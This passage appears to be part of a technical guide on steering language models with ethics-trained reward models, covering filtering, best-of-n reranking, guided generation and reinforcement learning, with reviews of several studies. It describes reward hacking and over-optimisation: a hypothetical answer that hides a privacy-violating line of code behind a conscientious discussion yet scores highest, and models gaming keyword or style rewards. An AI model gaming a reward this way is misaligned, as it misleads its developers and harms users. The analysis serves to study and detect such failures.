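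In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) tested Delphi, the model trained on crowdworkers' moral judgements, with a broader set of questions. They rewrote psychologists' questionnaires as statements that Delphi could judge, often with ten versions of each item to reduce the effect of wording. Delphi's answers generally put individual autonomy above community and divinity, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. These priorities resemble those of young, educated, liberal Americans, who probably supplied many of its training labels.

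But Delphi's answers weren't consistent. It rejected the claim that an action can never be wrong if it follows society's traditions, and also the claim that such an action may be wrong. It disagreed with every questionnaire item about harming someone for the greater good, yet approved of diverting a runaway streetcar to kill one person instead of five. It then rejected pushing a man off a bridge to save five, along with eight other cases of sacrificing one person for many. Many people also judge the streetcar and bridge cases differently, so that contrast alone isn't clearly a fault.

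Fraser and colleagues tested Delphi on 16 descriptions of behaviour that is odd but harmless, such as putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. Delphi classified 11 of them as wrong. People in an earlier study had rated the salad case 0.2 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4. A reward model with the same fault would give lower scores to answers that are merely unusual.

A developer could ask ethicists to write 50 harmless oddities of this kind, along with 200 contrast pairs and several rewordings of each. If the reward model fails this check, the developer can add some of these examples to its training data. The next check should use new examples about different facts, because a model trained to detect one misplaced line of code may still miss another.

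## Using the scores to choose among outputs

A developer whose reward model has passed these checks can use it to steer a language model without changing the language model's weights. The developer can block answers that score too low, generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, or use the scores to influence each word or action as the language model picks it. The first two methods work even if the developer rents the language model from another company.

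In a new set of invented scores for the consent example, A gets −1.0, B 0.2, C 1.6 and D 1.9. The reward model has learned to score C well above A and B, but it still ranks D first, even though D's code sends the location before the user agrees.

### Rejecting answers below a threshold

The method that takes the least computation is to score each finished answer and send it to the user only if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, the software can generate another answer, return a fixed message or send the answer to a person for review.

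How well a threshold works depends on the language model as well as the reward model. Suppose the threshold lets through 90% of the answers experts would accept and 10% of the ones they would reject. If experts would accept only 200 of 1,000 answers, then 180 good answers and 80 bad ones get through, so experts would reject 31% of the answers users see. If experts would accept 950 of the 1,000, only 5 of the 860 answers that get through are bad, but 95 of the 140 blocked answers are acceptable. A threshold is therefore best for a language model that is usually right, in a setting where a bad answer does much more harm than a missing one.

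In the consent example, a threshold of 1 would block A and B but let D through. No threshold can block D without also blocking C.

*EALM* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a filter of this kind for conversational search, in which a system answers questions in a dialogue with text it has retrieved or generated. The filter checks that text before the user sees it, so a developer could add it to an existing system. It is a classifier that predicts whether a text is acceptable under each of five ideas: common-sense morality, duties, justice, utilitarianism and virtue.

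Most of the labels came from crowdworkers, through the ETHICS dataset. Yu and colleagues rewrote the examples as yes-or-no questions, and the classifier answered 91.2% correctly on the ordinary test and 79.5% on a harder one. A standard classifier built on the same language model scored 90.5% and 78.4%, so the new design improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

For a second dataset, 25 people who had taken ethics courses judged scenarios that ChatGPT had written. Their labels are closer to expert labels than the crowdworkers' were, though most of *MOREBENCH*'s experts had much more training. The public version has only 100 training examples and 100 test examples, and the classifier's F1 score on it was only 44.5%.

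The labels in this dataset also show how hard it would be to turn five verdicts into one decision. The annotators judged that selling a faked painting to pay for a sick mother's treatment was acceptable under utilitarianism but under none of the other four ideas, so a filter that required approval under at least one idea would allow it. They judged that giving groceries to a homeless man when your own family is struggling was unacceptable under justice but acceptable under the other four, so a filter that required approval under all five would block it.

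A more basic problem is that these scenarios describe people's conduct, and a search system often has good reasons to describe bad conduct. A classifier trained on the scenarios might block an accurate account of a bribery scandal because bribery is wrong. Yu and colleagues tested the classifier but not a working search system, so their results don't show how many harmful answers the filter would stop or how many useful ones it would block.

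### Keeping the best of several answers

In reranking, also called best-of-n, the software draws n answers from the language model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Here it returns D, because 1.9 is higher than 1.6.

A separate check of what the code does can correct this. The software could run each answer's code in a simulated phone, leave the consent screen unanswered, and record whether any location data leave the phone. A and D fail. B passes because it contains no code, and C passes because its code waits for consent. Reranking B and C then selects C.

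The check works best as a requirement that an answer must meet before the software compares scores. If failing the check only lowered an answer's score by 0.2 points, D would drop to 1.7 and still beat C. The developer would have to find a penalty large enough for every prompt, whereas a requirement excludes D whatever its score. If the language model had produced only A, B and D, the software would return B, the bare refusal, because reranking can only choose among the answers already produced.

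Drawing more answers raises the chance that at least one is acceptable. If each answer independently has a one-in-five chance of being acceptable, that probability is 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83 for eight draws. If each has only a one-in-fifty chance, the probability for eight draws is 15%, and it takes about 88 draws to reach 83%.

These figures assume that every prompt is equally hard. If the language model instead always answers a fifth of the prompts well and the rest badly, one answer in five is still acceptable on average, but drawing eight answers to each prompt is no better than drawing one. The developer should therefore check how acceptable answers are spread across prompts before drawing more.

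Reranking also fails when the eight answers include an acceptable one but the reward model gives the highest score to an unacceptable one. This happens in the consent example when reranking omits the check.

### How far reranking moves the answers

Reranking changes how likely each answer is to reach the user. If no two answers have the same score, then with n draws, an answer that scores higher than a share u of the language model's possible answers becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. With four draws, the best answer becomes four times as likely, and an answer in the middle (u = 0.5) half as likely. With 64 draws, even an answer that scores higher than 90% of the others becomes about one-twelfth as likely.

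Researchers summarise this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, they divide its new probability by its old one, take the natural logarithm, and average the results over the answers that reranking returns. The unit is the nat. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.17 nats for n = 64. The first term, log n, is the upper limit, because reranking can make an answer at most n times as likely. The second term, (n − 1)/n, is subtracted because most of the returned answers get less than that full boost. On a geometric average, the returned answers have become about 1.9 times as likely at 0.64 nats and about 24 times as likely at 3.17 nats.

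Once n is large, doubling the number of draws doubles the computation but increases the divergence by only about 0.7 nats. Reranking therefore stays fairly close to what the language model would have written, which limits both how much it can improve the answers and how much damage a faulty reward model can do. But this limit applies only on average, so reranking can still make one rare kind of answer much more common.

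### When more draws make the answers worse

Suppose one answer in fifty resembles D, and the reward model always scores such answers highest. A user sees one of them 2% of the time with a single draw, 8% with four draws and 73% with 64. The average score rises with the number of draws because the software more often selects answers that the reward model overrates.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this kind of over-optimisation carefully. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues instead used a large "gold" reward model, which OpenAI had trained on contractors' rankings for InstructGPT. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then reranked answers with a smaller model and checked the top-ranked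 answers with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For reranking, the gold score followed a simple formula, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

α is the initial rate of improvement, and β measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25 (invented values), the peak would come at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws. By 9 nats, or about 22,000 draws, a quarter of the gain would be lost. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it on up to 60,000.

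They suggest two main reasons for the pattern. The first is that scores contain random errors, so the highest-scoring answer owes part of its score to luck. With ordinary random errors, this makes the real gains smaller than the gains in score but doesn't reverse them. The second, which probably explains the fall, is that some answers are unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped helping.

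Larger reward models held up better, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. These were GPT-3-era models, so the exact figure may not apply today, but a reward model trained on a few hundred expert labels may also be too weak to rerank outputs reliably.

The experiment also leaves out the problem with D, because the gold model's verdict was correct by definition. Real labellers can choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, which Gao and colleagues mention as a further source of over-optimisation. If ethicists who can't read code supplied both the training labels and the final check, D would look like a success at every stage.

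In a more recent experiment, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how much reranking can help when a reward model is trained on a given number of labels. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained smaller ones, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then used each smaller model to rerank up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score it reached at any number of draws.

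The best achievable gain grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained almost as much, 99.0%, so the experiment supports sharply diminishing returns more strongly than it supports this exact curve. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

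Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and σ is the spread of quality among the answers. The share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt is p, which represents how well labels on one prompt carry over to another. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more draws can't raise the limit, so developers should increase the number of draws only as they collect more labels.

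This principle is useful, but it can't be used to choose n because nobody knows p for a real dataset. With 2,000 comparisons, K reaches the logarithm at about 11,000 draws if p is 1, and at about 110 if p is 0.01. Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to find the best n in their experiment, but a developer would have to ask experts instead. One way is to draw 64 answers to each of 100 new prompts and find the answer that reranking would return from the first 1, 4, 16 and 64. Experts would judge these answers, at most 400 in total, without knowing which n produced each one. The developer could then choose the n where acceptance stops rising.

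Developers can also make reranking less sensitive to one model's errors. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work on ensembles, which combine several reward models, and on pessimism, which lowers a score when the evidence for it is weak. A developer can do both by training three reward models and using each answer's lowest score. If D scored 1.9, 2.3 and 0.7, and C scored 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4, the developer would choose C, because its lowest score is 1.4 and D's is 0.7. But if all three models had learned from ethicists who couldn't read the code, they would probably all overrate D. In one of the cited papers, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) conclude that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

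Another option is to pick an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely. If each answer's chance is proportional to e^score, the consent scores give D 51%, C 37%, B 9% and A 3%. This keeps the output closer to what the language model would have written, but the user would still get D about half the time and now sometimes get A. In the 2026 experiment, the best gain from this weighting grew with the number of labels in the same way as for best-of-n. Weighting seems unlikely to make up for having too few labels, and the separate check of the code is a much better way to deal with D.

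### Steering each choice as the model makes it

Guided generation applies the scores while the language model is still writing. For each possible next token, the software scores the text so far with that token added. It then multiplies the token's probability by e^(weight × score) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the answer will open with either "Sure", at 60%, or "Before", at 40%. If "Before" scores one point higher and the weight is 1, its probability rises to 64%.

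But a reward model trained on finished answers may score fragments inaccurately. D begins with a thoughtful discussion of users' rights, and the line of code that makes the answer unacceptable comes near the end. Guiding every token could push the language model towards conscientious openings without affecting that line. Scoring whole sentences or blocks of code gives the reward model more context to judge. It also takes less computation, as these rough figures for a 300-token answer show.

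| Method | Tokens the language model writes | Texts the reward model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, if the first answer passes | 300 | 1 |
| Reranking eight answers | 2,400 | 8 |
| Guiding 15 sentences, four options each | 1,200 | 60 |
| Guiding every token, 20 options each | 300 | 6,000 |

The language model can write the eight answers for reranking at the same time, so the user may not wait much longer than for one. Guided generation has to pause for scoring at every step. Guiding tokens also requires the language model's probabilities, which a company that rents out a model may not provide.

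Reranking usually makes more sense for ordinary written answers. Guidance is more useful for agents, systems that take actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, because reranking can't undo an action the agent has already taken. The two best-documented experiments on steering individual choices with ethical scores both use agents that play text games.

### Jiminy Cricket

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 text adventures from the 1980s. The player types actions such as "take lantern" and earns points for progress, and the games often reward bad behaviour. Graduate students and computer science undergraduates spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every morally significant action. They graded bad actions from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3. The researchers used these labels to measure how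 agents behaved when playing the games and, in one comparison, to steer that behaviour.

In the main experiment, the steering scores came from a classifier trained on the common-sense part of ETHICS. The agent estimated how many points each action would eventually bring. If the classifier's immorality score for an action was above a threshold, the software subtracted 10 from that estimate, which was enough to effectively ban the action. Because the agent was still learning the games, its own weights also adapted to the ban.

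| Agent | Immorality per game | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Ban based on the ETHICS classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Ban based on the students' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The ban reduced the agent's immorality score by 39%. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, but that seems to be how much higher the unsteered agent's score was than the steered agent's. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for just over half of the improvement. Without them, the score falls by about a quarter.

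Steering barely reduced the agents' performance, but they played these games badly even without it. They completed less than 4% of a game, so they rarely reached the point where progress requires doing something wrong. The human experts avoided most unnecessary wrongdoing, yet 17.2% of the actions that earned them points were still immoral. Steering would probably reduce a more capable agent's performance much more.

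Replacing the classifier's scores with the students' labels shows how much the classifier's mistakes mattered. With the labels, immorality fell by 96%, and the agent still completed almost as much of each game. The classifier was right on only 63.4% of a hard set of common-sense questions. Its input was also limited to a sentence describing the action, such as "I take lantern", without the story so far, so its scores couldn't reflect whose lantern it was.

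Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting an amount proportional to the immorality score instead of using a threshold. This did worse on both measures, with immorality of 2.42 and completion of 3.08%. A threshold ignores small differences in the score, which are mostly noise when the classifier is this inaccurate.

### Steering agents that have finished training

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, steered agents after they had been trained. They used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the player picks from a list of actions. Its labels mark actions such as deceiving, killing or gaining power. The paper mentions both experts and crowdworkers as annotators but doesn't indicate that any of them were ethicists.

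The researchers trained an agent to earn points in each of ten games. They also trained a small classifier for each kind of bad behaviour, using other games. At each choice, the software turned the classifier's output into a set of probabilities that favoured the less harmful actions, and mixed it with the agent's own:

new probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

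In one scene, the player can either snap a wounded man's neck or take his supplies and leave him alive. Suppose the agent gives killing him an 80% chance and the classifier gives it 10%. Mixing the two with α = 0.5 makes the chance of killing him 45%, and with α = 0.2 it is 66%. Unlike the ban in Jiminy Cricket, mixing leaves a substantial chance of the worst action unless α is close to 1.

The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and harm as a percentage of that done by an agent that chooses at random. The figures for α = 0.2 come from the extended version of *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025).

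| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Same agent, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 103 |
| Same agent, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Same agent, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Trained with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |

At α = 0.5, violations fell by 62 points, but the agent lost nearly half of its game points and 80% of its advantage over random choice. At α = 1, it earned no more than the random agent. These totals are averages over agents that each avoided one kind of behaviour. The results for single behaviours are better. With α = 1, steering against killing reduced killing from 162 to 50, and steering against deception reduced deception from 142 to 65.

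Even α = 0.2 reduced the agent's points by a third and removed 90% of the violations it committed beyond those expected from random choice, which is a surprisingly large effect for such a small weight. This may be because the method turns the agent's estimates of future points into probabilities. If the software then draws actions at random, the agent will sometimes take actions with low estimates, whatever the classifiers predict. A test with the same random draws and α = 0 would show how much of the change comes from the classifiers.

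The classifiers also raised many false alarms. Their average accuracy was 88.8%, but most kinds of bad behaviour are rare, so even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the actions it flags. The killing classifier caught 94% of killings, but its F1 score of 0.20 implies that only about one in nine of the actions it flagged involved killing. For unfairness, the figure was about one in 75. Mujtaba and colleagues preferred false alarms to missed violations, which is reasonable if violations are serious, but every false alarm can steer the agent away from a harmless action that would have earned points.

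An agent trained with a penalty for harm, a method from earlier work, kept 93% of the points and had only slightly more violations than the agent steered with α = 0.5. A developer who can retrain the agent would therefore usually do better to retrain it, at least on these totals. Steering at the moment of choice is most useful when retraining is impossible or when different users need different settings. Steering can also easily be turned towards harm. The researchers used the same classifiers to push the penalty-trained agent back towards harmful behaviour, and anyone who controls α could do the same.

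### Banning or weighing

More accurate classifiers wouldn't be enough to recover the lost points. The researchers used MACHIAVELLI's own labels to build an agent that always minimised violations, and it earned only 13.1% of the points because it ignored everything else. In Jiminy Cricket, the ban based on the students' labels let the agent pursue points through any action that wasn't immoral, and it lost very little progress.

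This is a good reason to ban unacceptable options first and then let the language model or agent choose among the rest, if the developer can reliably test for what is unacceptable. The test for location data is a suitable basis for a ban because it checks a fact about the code. If a classifier is right about only one flagged action in nine, a ban would mostly block harmless actions. Its score would be better used to decide which actions a person should review before the agent takes them, especially irreversible ones.

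## Training the language model on the scores

Reranking requires generating several answers for every question. A developer who can change the language model's weights can instead train it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model may then give a good answer on the first try, but it can also learn the reward model's mistakes, and removing them means training the language model again.

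### Fine-tuning on the highest-scored answers

In the simplest method, the developer samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the ones that score highest and trains the language model to reproduce them. In the consent example, this would teach the model to write answers like D unless a check of the code removed them first.

Jin, Ying and colleagues (2026) used this method in *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics*, with labels from six people they call expert annotators. The appendix describes them as undergraduates aged 18 to 20 with formal training in medicine and biomedical ethics. They had more relevant training than most crowdworkers, but few people would call them ethicists.

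The students marked answers on six yes-or-no points. Two were about risk, such as whether an answer broke a law or encouraged something unsafe. The other four were about quality, namely whether the answer recognised the ethical issue, cited laws or guidelines, gave practical advice and showed empathy. The researchers trained an evaluator to predict these marks. They then had a large model, DeepSeek-R1, answer new questions, and fine-tuned a model about a hundredth of its size on the answers that passed all six points. After each of five rounds, they generated more questions about the topics on which the small model did worst.

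The small model's share of risky answers fell from 16.2% to 4.9% after one round and 3.2% after five, roughly matching the 3.4% of its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Its average quality score rose from 47% to 99%, well above the teacher's 87%, but this is less impressive than it looks, partly because the model that graded the test came from the same family as the evaluator that had picked the training answers. A quality score of 99% means that nearly all of the safe answers cited a law or guideline, yet the small model got only 43% of multiple-choice questions about such rules right. It may have learned to cite rules without learning what they require. A developer who rewards citations should also check that each cited rule exists and applies to the case.

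### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

Reinforcement learning uses the low scores as well as the high ones. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the software makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The usual aim is to maximise

average score − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

The first term is the average score of the answers that the model now writes. The KL divergence, the same measure used for reranking, shows how far the probabilities of those answers have moved from the starting model's. The developer chooses λ, the number of points subtracted from the score for each nat of divergence. This penalty helps to keep the text fluent, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

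If the four answers in the consent example were the only possible ones, the best solution would make each answer's probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/λ). The starting probabilities here are invented.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −1.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Starting model | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Trained with λ = 10 | 45% | 20% | 23% | 12% |
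| Trained with λ = 1 | 9% | 12% | 47% | 32% |
| Trained with λ = 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 91% |

With a large penalty, the model stays almost unchanged, and with a small one, it gives D nearly every time. With λ = 1, C is the most likely answer, but only because the starting model wrote C twice as often as D. The penalty reduces the effect of the reward model's mistake but doesn't correct it.

Real models have too many possible answers to calculate the solution directly, so the software approaches it in small steps. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO draws a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. For A, B, C and D, this gives −1.4, −0.4, 0.8 and 1.1. The software then raises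 the probability of answers with positive values and lowers the probability of the rest, limiting how much each update can change them. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), typically trains a second network to predict the expected score instead of using the group's average.

The developer can include the test for location data by giving every answer that fails it a score of −3. A and D then get −1.0, B gets 0.6 and C gets 1.3. C now gains the most, as it should, but B, the bare refusal, also becomes more likely because it scores well compared with the two answers that failed. Developers who add a strict check like this should watch how often the model refuses.

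### When training is worth its cost

Suppose a training run generates 16 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and updating the weights takes twice as much computation as generating the answers. The run then takes as much computation as generating 480,000 answers. Reranking eight answers requires seven extra answers per question, so after about 69,000 questions, training would have used less computation than reranking, ignoring scoring. A popular chatbot would reach that number very quickly, but a hospital's internal tool with 50 questions a day would take almost four years.

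Training also makes sense when users can't wait for the model to generate several answers, or when good answers are so rare that reranking seldom finds one. But reranking is better while the labels are still changing, since the developer can replace the reward model without retraining the language model.

Reranking is usually worth trying first. If experts don't prefer the highest-scoring of 16 answers to a random one, the scores aren't good enough to train on.

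### Rewarding whole sentences

In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2 to continue stories with fewer descriptions of bad behaviour. For two of their three story collections, the reward came from the comic-strip classifier, updated with labelled sentences from each collection. That classifier didn't work well on the third, a set of everyday stories, so they collected new labels and trained another. The paper doesn't mention any ethicists among the labellers.

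GPT-2 wrote one sentence at a time, and the classifier marked each one as acceptable or unacceptable. The software increased the loss for unacceptable sentences. The researchers used no KL penalty and relied on the ordinary word-prediction loss to keep the text coherent.

They then asked crowdworkers to judge sentences the model generated before and after this training. The table shows how much the share of unacceptable sentences fell relative to its starting level.

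| Stories | Sentences tested | Reduction according to the classifier | Reduction according to crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | 50 | 59% | 61% |
| Plot ideas for popular fiction | 50 | 27% | 27% |
| Science fiction | 300 | 55% | 31% |

The method worked, though it's hard to say how well. For the plot ideas, the crowdworkers' figure fell from 73% to 53%, but with so few sentences the real drop could be anywhere from about 1 to 38 percentage points. On science fiction, the largest test, the classifier measured a much bigger improvement than people saw. The same happened with a classifier of toxic comments on a balanced dataset. The classifier measured a 35% reduction, while crowdworkers saw 13%. A developer should therefore never report the reward model's own figure as the result.

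The classifier also judged each sentence without its context. One sentence the paper lists as unacceptable describes a character locking a door behind other people, which could happen during a kidnapping or an escape from one.

### Spreading the reward over the steps

A single score for a finished answer doesn't show which parts were good or bad. *Aligning Generative Language Models with Human Values*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, introduced SENSEI, a method meant to work this out during training. It adds a small network, called a critic, to GPT-2. After each token, the critic predicts the final score minus a KL penalty, and SENSEI uses these predictions to choose which tokens to make more likely.

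If the reward model could read code, a critic might predict a high score throughout D's discussion of privacy and a much lower one at the line that sends the location. The training would then discourage that line in particular. But a critic learns only from the reward model's scores, so it can't learn to detect a fault that those scores don't reflect.

Liu and colleagues trained separate reward classifiers on *Moral Stories*, on the duties part of ETHICS and on a dataset of toxic text. Crowdworkers had supplied the judgements for *Moral Stories* and ETHICS, and a commercial toxicity detector had scored the toxic text. The researchers compared SENSEI with several other methods, including ordinary fine-tuning on only the good examples. On *Moral Stories*, the results depended heavily on who judged them.

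| Method | Classified as moral | Crowdworkers' rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all examples | 55.8% | 4.77 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples only | 60.4% | 5.22 |
| SENSEI | 93.5% | 5.25 |

The classifier in the middle column also supplied SENSEI's reward. By its measure, SENSEI beat fine-tuning on good examples by 33 percentage points, but crowdworkers saw almost no difference. The pattern was similar on ETHICS. On the toxicity data, crowdworkers rated SENSEI visibly higher, at 5.61 to 5.25.

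Removing the critic reduced the classifier's figure on *Moral Stories* from 93.5% to 87.4%, but crowdworkers didn't rate that version, so it isn't clear whether spreading the reward produced better text. The study also included reranking, but used a different model to rank answers than to supply the reward, so the comparison doesn't show whether training beats reranking with the same scores. Before committing to reinforcement learning, a developer should fine-tune a model on good answers and have people compare the results of the two methods.

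### Why reinforcement learning fell back to the baseline

In *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026) used AI-generated rewards. They first fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, an open model from Google, on crowdworkers' labels from ETHICS. For the reinforcement learning, they trained a small reward model for each of the dataset's five parts on preferences from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a second version, OpenAI's GPT-OSS scored the answers directly. The table shows how often the model's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' labels.

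| Part of ETHICS | Before training | Fine-tuning | Trained reward model | GPT-OSS as scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 52.0% | 62.7% | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| Virtue | 55.5% | 78.6% | 56.4% | 56.6% |
| Utilitarianism | 33.3% | 96.9% | 32.2% | 33.6% |
| Duties | 51.2% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| Justice | 57.9% | 61.5% | 59.5% | 57.0% |

Fine-tuning led to a large gain on virtue and an even larger one on utilitarianism. The researchers found that an answer's position in the utilitarianism part revealed its label, so that gain is probably inflated. After reinforcement learning, every figure was within two points of the untrained model's.

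Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues blame reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task well. They found that the scorers gave low marks even to well-reasoned answers, and suggest that the model got a higher reward by returning to generic ones. But their own results count against this. The trained reward models scored the fine-tuned model's answers above the untrained model's in 69–83% of comparisons, so returning to generic answers should have lowered the reward. They also scored the fine-tuned answers above those from reinforcement learning in all five parts, though only barely for virtue and justice. Reward and quality therefore both seem to have fallen, whereas reward hacking would have raised the reward. Low marks alone shouldn't have much effect either, because training depends mainly on which answers score higher than expected.

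A simpler explanation is that the reinforcement learning started from the untrained model and barely changed it. That would account for all ten results being so close to the untrained model's. The paper presents fine-tuning as the first phase but doesn't state outright which saved version the next phase used. The reinforcement learning may also have been unstable and erased what the model had learned in fine-tuning, although it would be a coincidence for the accuracy to end up so close to the untrained model's every time.

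The reward was also poorly suited to the test. Gemini judged which of two justifications was better, and the researchers tested the reward models on pairs in which Gemini's text was always meant to score higher than text from Meta's Llama 2. A reward model could do well on such pairs by recognising Gemini's style, without learning which verdict is right. For justice, the reward model scored the supposedly worse text higher in about 94% of pairs. The paper counts these pairs as correct and reports 93.75% accuracy, because the rejected texts turned out to be more detailed. So even successful training on these scores might not have improved the verdicts.

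A developer can easily rule out most of these problems by measuring the model's accuracy before the first update. It should match the accuracy of the fine-tuned model. The developer should also check that the reward model ranks known good answers above known bad ones, and stop if it doesn't.

### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tried to teach a small model to reason according to a chosen moral theory. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 which of two actions each theory favours in 680 dilemmas on which crowdworkers had disagreed. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will. Claude answered that utilitarianism favours killing him. Many utilitarians would object that killing the wounded invites reprisals and makes wars worse, so it would have been useful for ethicists to check Claude's labels.

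The model's reward was 3 points for choosing Claude's action, −1 for choosing the other and −3 if its choice was unclear. The model also earned 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning that was on a list associated with the theory, up to a maximum of 2 points.

An and Du chose these numbers so that keywords could never make up for a wrong verdict. A wrong answer full of keywords gets 1 point, and a right answer without any gets 3. But they used GRPO with four answers to each prompt, and if all four reach the same verdict, their scores differ only because of keywords. As the model becomes more consistent, more of the training rewards keyword use. Nothing in the reward measures whether the reasons support the verdict. A developer who combines rewards should check which part still varies late in training.

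Training raised the model's alignment score from 0.207 to 0.964 for utilitarianism and from 0.207 to 0.657 for deontology. It didn't help with virtue ethics, which the model already favoured. The scores come from a formula that compares the three theories and can exaggerate small differences, and they are not shares of correct verdicts. The researchers picked the best version of each model using the same 50 dilemmas on which they reported its score. The deontology score peaked halfway through training and then fell, so choosing the version this way probably made that result look better than it would on new dilemmas.

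Zhang and colleagues used a much more detailed reward, based on the rubrics that ethicists and other experts wrote for *MOREBENCH*. GPT-5, rather than the experts, graded sample answers, and the researchers trained a small judge to copy its grading because using GPT-5 throughout would have cost too much. The judge agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of the main dilemmas and 69% of those tied to a moral theory. Training with the most effective of five algorithms raised one model's score on the main dilemmas from 0.37 to 0.67.

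The answers also became very similar. In one dilemma, a fashion blogger must choose between praising a bad dress and losing a brand's support. All six answers that the paper shows, from three algorithms, describe the situation, list pros and cons, and recommend an honest but constructive review and a private word to the brand. This is sensible advice, but if a model always recommended this kind of compromise, its answers would hide the disagreement on dilemmas that divide ethicists.

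*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found many of the benchmark's criteria unnecessarily hard to satisfy and rewrote 44% of them. A model trained on such criteria may raise its rubric score partly by learning their particular phrasing instead of reasoning better.

### Steadier verdicts without better judgement

*Consistency Is Not Validity* describes a Google DeepMind experiment that rewarded Gemma-4 4B for the quality of its whole moral arguments, which the model judged itself. The researchers took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used logic software to confirm that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties as formalised. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the viewpoint of an assigned moral theory, then compared every pair in both orders.

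The researchers also tested the original model with four carefully chosen examples in its prompt and no extra training.

| Test | Original model | After training | Original with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever side tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
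| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

After training, the model gave much more consistent verdicts, but it was just as likely as before to side with whoever told the story, and it was slightly worse at interpreting fables. The reward didn't depend on whether the model had questioned the facts in the prompt, so a confident argument based on a one-sided account could earn a high reward. The model also began to use words such as "must" and "should" more often, which it favoured when judging.

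The four examples improved steadiness more than the training did and needed almost no resources, but they made the model much more likely to accept the user's framing. A developer should try examples like these before training, and test for good judgement separately from consistency. The study trained one small model, with one run of each version, so larger models or a fixed outside judge might give different results.

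### Signs that the score and the experts are parting

The score can rise during training because the answers are improving or because of over-optimisation. The most direct way to tell which is to save the model every hundred updates or so and have experts compare its answers with the starting model's, without knowing which is which. If the score keeps rising but the experts' preference for the new answers levels off or falls, a higher score no longer indicates better answers. With 100 comparisons, a 60% preference has a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%, so one disappointing result isn't conclusive.

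Several cheaper signs can tell the developer when to ask the experts sooner:

- **The answers keep getting longer.** In the DeepMind study, they grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite a length penalty. The penalty compared each argument with the others in its group, so it had no effect when all eight grew together.
- **Different prompts start to get the same structure, phrases or compromise.** Reading 20 answers side by side is often enough to notice this.
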